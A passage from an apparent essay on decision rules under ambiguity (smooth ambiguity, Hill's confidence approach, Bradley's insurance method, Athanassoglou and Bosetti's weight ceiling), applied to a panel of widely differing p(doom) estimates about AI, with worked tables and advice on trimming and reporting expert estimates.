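The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses all the estimates and lets some count more than others. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, recommend it for problems where scientists have many models and little evidence for choosing between them. Its formula is

V(a) = Σ μ_m × φ(EU_m(a))

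EU_m(a) is the option's expected utility according to estimate m, and μ_m is the decision-maker's credence that m is correct. The function φ is curved so that very bad results count more than proportionally. If φ were linear, the formula would be ordinary expected value.

One simple choice of φ squares each expected loss. With equal weights on the seven estimates, the average squared loss is 1,309 for doing nothing, 461 for the policy and 2,897 for the ban, so this rule favours the policy, as the plain arithmetic mean already did. It is more useful to ask how far the pessimist's weight could fall before the decision changed. The next table assumes that the other six estimates share the remaining weight equally.

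| How expected losses count | Weight the 95% estimate needs for the policy to win |
|---|---|
| In proportion to their size | 9.6% |
| Squared | 0.6% |
| Raised to the fourth power | 0.004% |
| Only the largest counts (maxmin) | Any, as long as it is in the set |

Suppose the seismic committee's method gave the pessimist a community weight of one in a hundred. Someone who counts losses in proportion to their size would reject the policy, and someone who squares them would adopt it. At a weight of one in a thousand, both would reject it. Under the smooth model, unlike the maxmin rule, people therefore have a reason to argue about how credible the pessimist is.

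Heal and Millner show how φ shifts the weights when someone considers a small change in policy. Each estimate's weight becomes

μ̂_m = μ_m φ′(EU_m) / Σ μ_n φ′(EU_n)

where φ′ is the slope of φ. With squared losses and no policy in place, a pessimist who starts with a weight of 1% ends up with 23%. If φ is steep enough at the bottom, the most pessimistic estimates take nearly all the weight. Heal and Millner also cite a result that greater aversion to ambiguity raises the best level of spending on emissions cuts if cuts help most under the models that predict the worst outcomes. The example policy fits that condition, because it saves 47.5 units before costs if the pessimist is right and almost nothing if the optimist is.

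The decision-maker has to supply both the weights and the curve φ, and the table shows that the choice of curve can change the required weight by a factor of more than a thousand. Someone can therefore choose φ to get the answer they want without making any claim about AI.

Alpha-maxmin and the smooth model also violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Heal and Millner illustrate it with a bet on a horse. Suppose you get a trip to Rome if the horse loses, and you would rather have Paris than London if it wins. Replacing Rome with Los Angeles shouldn't change whether you prefer Paris to London. With squared losses, changing a part of the outcome that the choice doesn't affect can reverse the choice.

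Heal and Millner accept that someone might keep the principle even though it requires naming a single probability. But when models disagree and humanity's future is at stake, they call it "at best bold, and at worst dishonest" to act as if we know things we don't. That criticism fairly applies to anyone who reports a p(doom) of 16.3% without saying how it arose. It also applies with some force to the alternatives, since nobody knows the right values of α, μ or φ.

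### Wider ranges for bigger decisions

Another approach is to let the stakes of a decision determine which estimates count. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, starts from two urns of black and white balls. You have watched a million draws from one urn, half of them black, and know nothing about the mix in the other. You might put the chance of drawing black at 50% for both, but you would be much surer of the first figure. Hill proposes that when more is at stake, people should be surer of a belief before they rely on it.

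An example in *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) shows how this differs from using a fixed range. A governor can bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of a million. He knows that at most 10,000 are red. His advisers, who haven't counted them, think at most ten are. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red, and a large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. If ten balls are red, both bets make money on average, about $9,990 for the small one. If 10,000 are red, both lose money on average. Someone who uses one fixed range and values every dollar equally must take both bets or neither. Hill's governor can reasonably trust his advisers for the small bet and refuse the large one.

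The formal version replaces the set of priors with a series of nested sets, each containing the one before. Combined with the maxmin rule, it scores an option by

V(a) = min over p in D(a) of E_p U(a)

where D(a) is the set that the decision-maker requires for the stakes of option a. Hill calls D the cautiousness coefficient. Higher stakes call for a larger set.

Removing one estimate at a time from each end of the panel gives four nested ranges. The table applies them to the policy and to a much smaller decision, in which a saver can either spend $1,000 now or lock it in a pension. The pension will be worth $1,150 to her if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one.

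| Range | Worst-case value of the pension | Worst case without the policy | Worst case with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% only | $1,115.50 | −3 | −7.5 |
| 1% to 5% | $1,092.50 | −5 | −8.5 |
| 0.1% to 10% | $1,035 | −10 | −11 |
| 0.000001% to 95% | $57.50 | −95 | −53.5 |

Suppose the saver thinks that a $1,000 decision requires her to consider only estimates from 1% to 5%. That range excludes the 95% estimate, so she puts the money in the pension. When advising a government on the policy, she might consider the full range, which includes the 95% estimate, and so recommend the policy. She would look inconsistent to anyone who asked her for a single p(doom). Hill would answer that the saver's beliefs are the same in both cases, but that she requires more confidence in them for the second decision.

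The narrower ranges need not contain the estimates closest to the middle. Hill describes a scientific community with its leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally everyone. If the pessimist were one of the leading scientists, even the narrowest range would include the 95% estimate, and the saver would have to consider it when planning her pension.

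In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley (2024) instead has scientists order the ranges by the quantity and quality of the evidence, so the decision-maker only chooses how much confidence to require. Insurers need a method like this because their models disagree. One Florida assessment of hurricane losses used 972 models, but the standard record of Atlantic hurricanes has only about 300 storms, a third of them major, which is too little data to show which models are best.

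Under Bradley's proposal, an insurer chooses an acceptable probability of ruin and a level of confidence, which determines the range of estimates it considers. It then holds enough capital to keep the probability of ruin below that limit on every estimate in the range. In his example, an insurer that considers three loss curves and accepts a 0.2% chance of ruin needs about $10 million, while a reinsurer that trusts just one of the curves needs $8 million.

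Bradley points out that most rules for deciding without agreed probabilities offer little guidance on how large the set of estimates should be. If an insurer includes every model, its premiums can rise above what anyone will pay, but a rule for excluding some models may be arbitrary. An insurer that sets the range too wide will find out when it loses customers, while a government that prepares for a 95% risk of extinction gets no comparable signal. Bradley also notes that where the evidence is thinner, the same level of confidence requires a wider range. For AI, even modest confidence might require a very wide one.

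### When the stakes are always at their highest

An obvious objection to Hill's approach is that existential stakes will always require the widest range. A government following the approach would then use the full range for every serious decision about AI, and the maxmin rule would let the most pessimistic estimate determine the choice. The approach would exclude the 95% estimate from pension planning, where few people wanted to use it, but not from the AI decisions in dispute.

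Hill's 2013 version makes this difficult to avoid. It measures the stakes of an option by its worst possible consequence, and it requires every range in the series to be the right one at some level of stakes. If nothing is worse than an existential catastrophe, anyone who includes the 95% estimate, even if only in the widest range, has to use it for existential risk. Taken literally, this measure would also require the saver to use the estimate, since she might die in the catastrophe whether or not she had a pension. Hill offers the worst consequence as one of several possible measures.

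Stakes could instead be measured by how much the choice could change. The saver would then risk only $1,000, which seems right, but splitting a large policy into small ones could change whether it is accepted. Suppose a government divides the example policy into 1,000 steps, each costing 0.006 units and providing a thousandth of the protection. If each step is minor enough to be judged on the range from 1% to 5%, its benefit is at most 0.0025 units, which is less than its cost, so the government rejects all 1,000. The same policy would pass if it were judged as a whole on the full range. Someone would have to decide which decisions to group together, which is no easier than deciding whose estimates to trim.

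Another reply is that the widest range need not include every published estimate. In the urn example, the range stopped at 1% red balls because the governor knew there couldn't be more. That is a sound reason for a limit, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, so deciding what the widest range includes brings back the original problem.

The most promising reply is to keep the wide range and drop the maxmin rule, since Hill's approach also works with other rules. Alpha-maxmin with α at 10% would use the full range and reject the policy. Under Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, one option beats another only if it is better on every estimate in the set. The policy is better on one of the seven estimates and worse on six, so neither option wins and the status quo stays. The pessimist's estimate is enough to prevent the policy from being ruled out, but not enough to get it adopted.

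Requiring unanimity can also let an outlier decide. Heal and Millner complain that if 999 of 1,000 plausible estimates favour a policy, Bewley's rule still can't rank it above the alternative. If six panel members said 95% and one said 0.000001%, the one optimist would block the policy, so control would pass from whoever is most frightened to whoever prefers the status quo.

### A ceiling on one expert's weight

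Athanassoglou and Bosetti's model starts from an average in which all N experts have equal weight and lets the decision-maker choose how far to stray from it. The weights w must be non-negative and add up to one, and they must satisfy

√( Σ (w_n − 1/N)² ) ≤ b

If b = 0, the experts must be weighted equally. Raising b to its maximum, √((N − 1)/N), permits every weighting, including one that gives all the weight to a single expert. The decision-maker finds the best and worst expected results among the permitted weightings and combines them using α, as in alpha-maxmin. When α = 1, raising b from zero to its maximum moves the decision-maker from the plain average to the maxmin rule.

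For a single outlier, b acts as a ceiling. No expert's weight can exceed

1/N + b × √((N − 1)/N)

The table applies this to the panel. The last column gives the value of α above which the policy beats doing nothing.

| b | Most weight for one member | Lowest average | Highest average | Adopt if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% | Adopt at any α |
| 0.1 | 23.5% | 7.8% | 24.8% | 25% |
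| 0.3 | 42.1% | 1.0% | 41.9% | 27% |
| 0.926 | 100% | 0.000001% | 95% | 13% |

Once b reaches about 0.154, the permitted weightings include dropping any one member, whether the pessimist or someone else, and averaging the other six. The decision-maker then considers trimming alongside other possibilities, which seems a fair way to treat a disputed estimate.

The ceiling restricts a lone pessimist more in a larger group. Among the 1,001 people, a fully cautious decision-maker (α = 1) rejects the policy if b is below 0.097 and adopts it if b is higher. At b = 0.097, the pessimist can have up to 9.8% of the weight, about 98 times an equal share. A lone pessimist therefore can't decide the outcome unless someone deliberately sets b high enough to allow them far more than an equal share. But the ceiling is the same for everyone, however good or bad their reasons, so it limits a correct outlier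 as much as a mistaken one.

Athanassoglou and Bosetti acknowledge a related weakness. They warn that if one expert says the water in a container is freezing and another says it is boiling, a decision-maker using a small b considers only tepid water. However, averaging the two experts' distributions gives some chance of freezing and some chance of boiling, and only the average temperature is tepid. The drawback is instead that the decision-maker never asks what would happen if one expert were right.

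They tested the model on a survey about European research spending on solar power. Sixteen experts estimated what solar electricity would cost in 2030 if spending stayed the same, rose by 50% or doubled. Two gave answers that broke the laws of probability, which left 14. The table shows the expected net benefit in billions of dollars.

| Research spending | Equal weights | Worst weighting | Best weighting |
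|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| Up 50% | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | about 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

Doubling was the best choice for most combinations of b and α. When every weighting is permitted, doubling is better than unchanged spending on these figures unless α is above about 93%. The result also held for most subsets of the panel. Three of the 14 experts had such different views that a panel of only those three would usually have chosen the 50% increase.

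The solar decision was easier than one about extinction because its worst case was modest. If the research achieved nothing, Europe would lose only what the money could have done elsewhere, so the most pessimistic expert's estimate could make doubling look wasteful but not disastrous. With existential risk, the worst case under the highest estimate is far worse than the cost of most precautions, so b and α matter much more.

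### Reporting the estimates

With any of these methods, someone could choose the settings after seeing the results. Whoever compiles the estimates can limit this with three habits, whatever rule the decision-maker uses.

One way is to choose the trimming rule before collecting the estimates. Otherwise, someone who likes the example policy can report the panel's full average of 16.3%, and someone who dislikes it can call the pessimist an outlier and report 3.2%. The Department of Energy chose its rule for expert 5 when it already knew roughly how he affected the results. Choosing the rule beforehand prevents this, but someone still has to judge which rule is sensible. It also helps less with public p(doom) figures than with a new survey, because anyone writing a rule for Yudkowsky and Andreessen already knows what they said.

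The rule should also say how to handle slips. If the compiler asks every respondent to confirm their answer before anyone sees the totals, a person who typed 95 instead of 0.95 can correct it, and nobody has to guess what they meant. Athanassoglou and Bosetti set another good example: they excluded two experts for giving incoherent answers, and applied the same test to everyone.

The compiler should also apply the rule at both ends and state which scale it uses. Applying it at both ends keeps the compiler from looking for mistakes only in the alarming estimates, but the rule still isn't neutral, because the scale affects which estimates it removes. Suppose the rule removes any estimate more than 50 percentage points from the panel's median of 3%. Only the 95% estimate goes, and the average falls to 3.2%. If the rule instead removes any estimate more than three units from the median in base-10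 log-odds, only the 0.000001% estimate goes, and the average rises to 19%. The two versions lead to opposite decisions about the policy, even though each treats high and low estimates alike.

Removing a fixed number of estimates from each end avoids this, because the order of the estimates is the same on every scale. But it discards estimates even when none of them is extreme. The compiler has to judge which fault matters less for the purpose at hand. Elkin and Pettigrew likewise conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no method of combining opinions suits every occasion.

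Finally, the compiler should report the results with all the estimates, without the highest, without the lowest and without either, so that readers can see when a conclusion depends on one person. The panel's four averages are all above 3%. If a policy were worth its cost whenever the risk exceeded 2%, anyone using one of those averages could judge the policy without deciding whether the pessimist is an outlier.

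Some of the averages fall above the 12% threshold and others below it, so reporting them all doesn't show readers which to use. It also helps to report the weight at which the decision changes. For someone who counts losses in proportion to their size, that happens when the 95% estimate gets a weight of 9.6%. Readers can then consider whether the pessimist has at least a one in ten chance of being right, which they have to judge from the pessimist's argument rather than from how unusual the number looks. No way of reporting the panel's estimates can make up for the people the compiler never asked.
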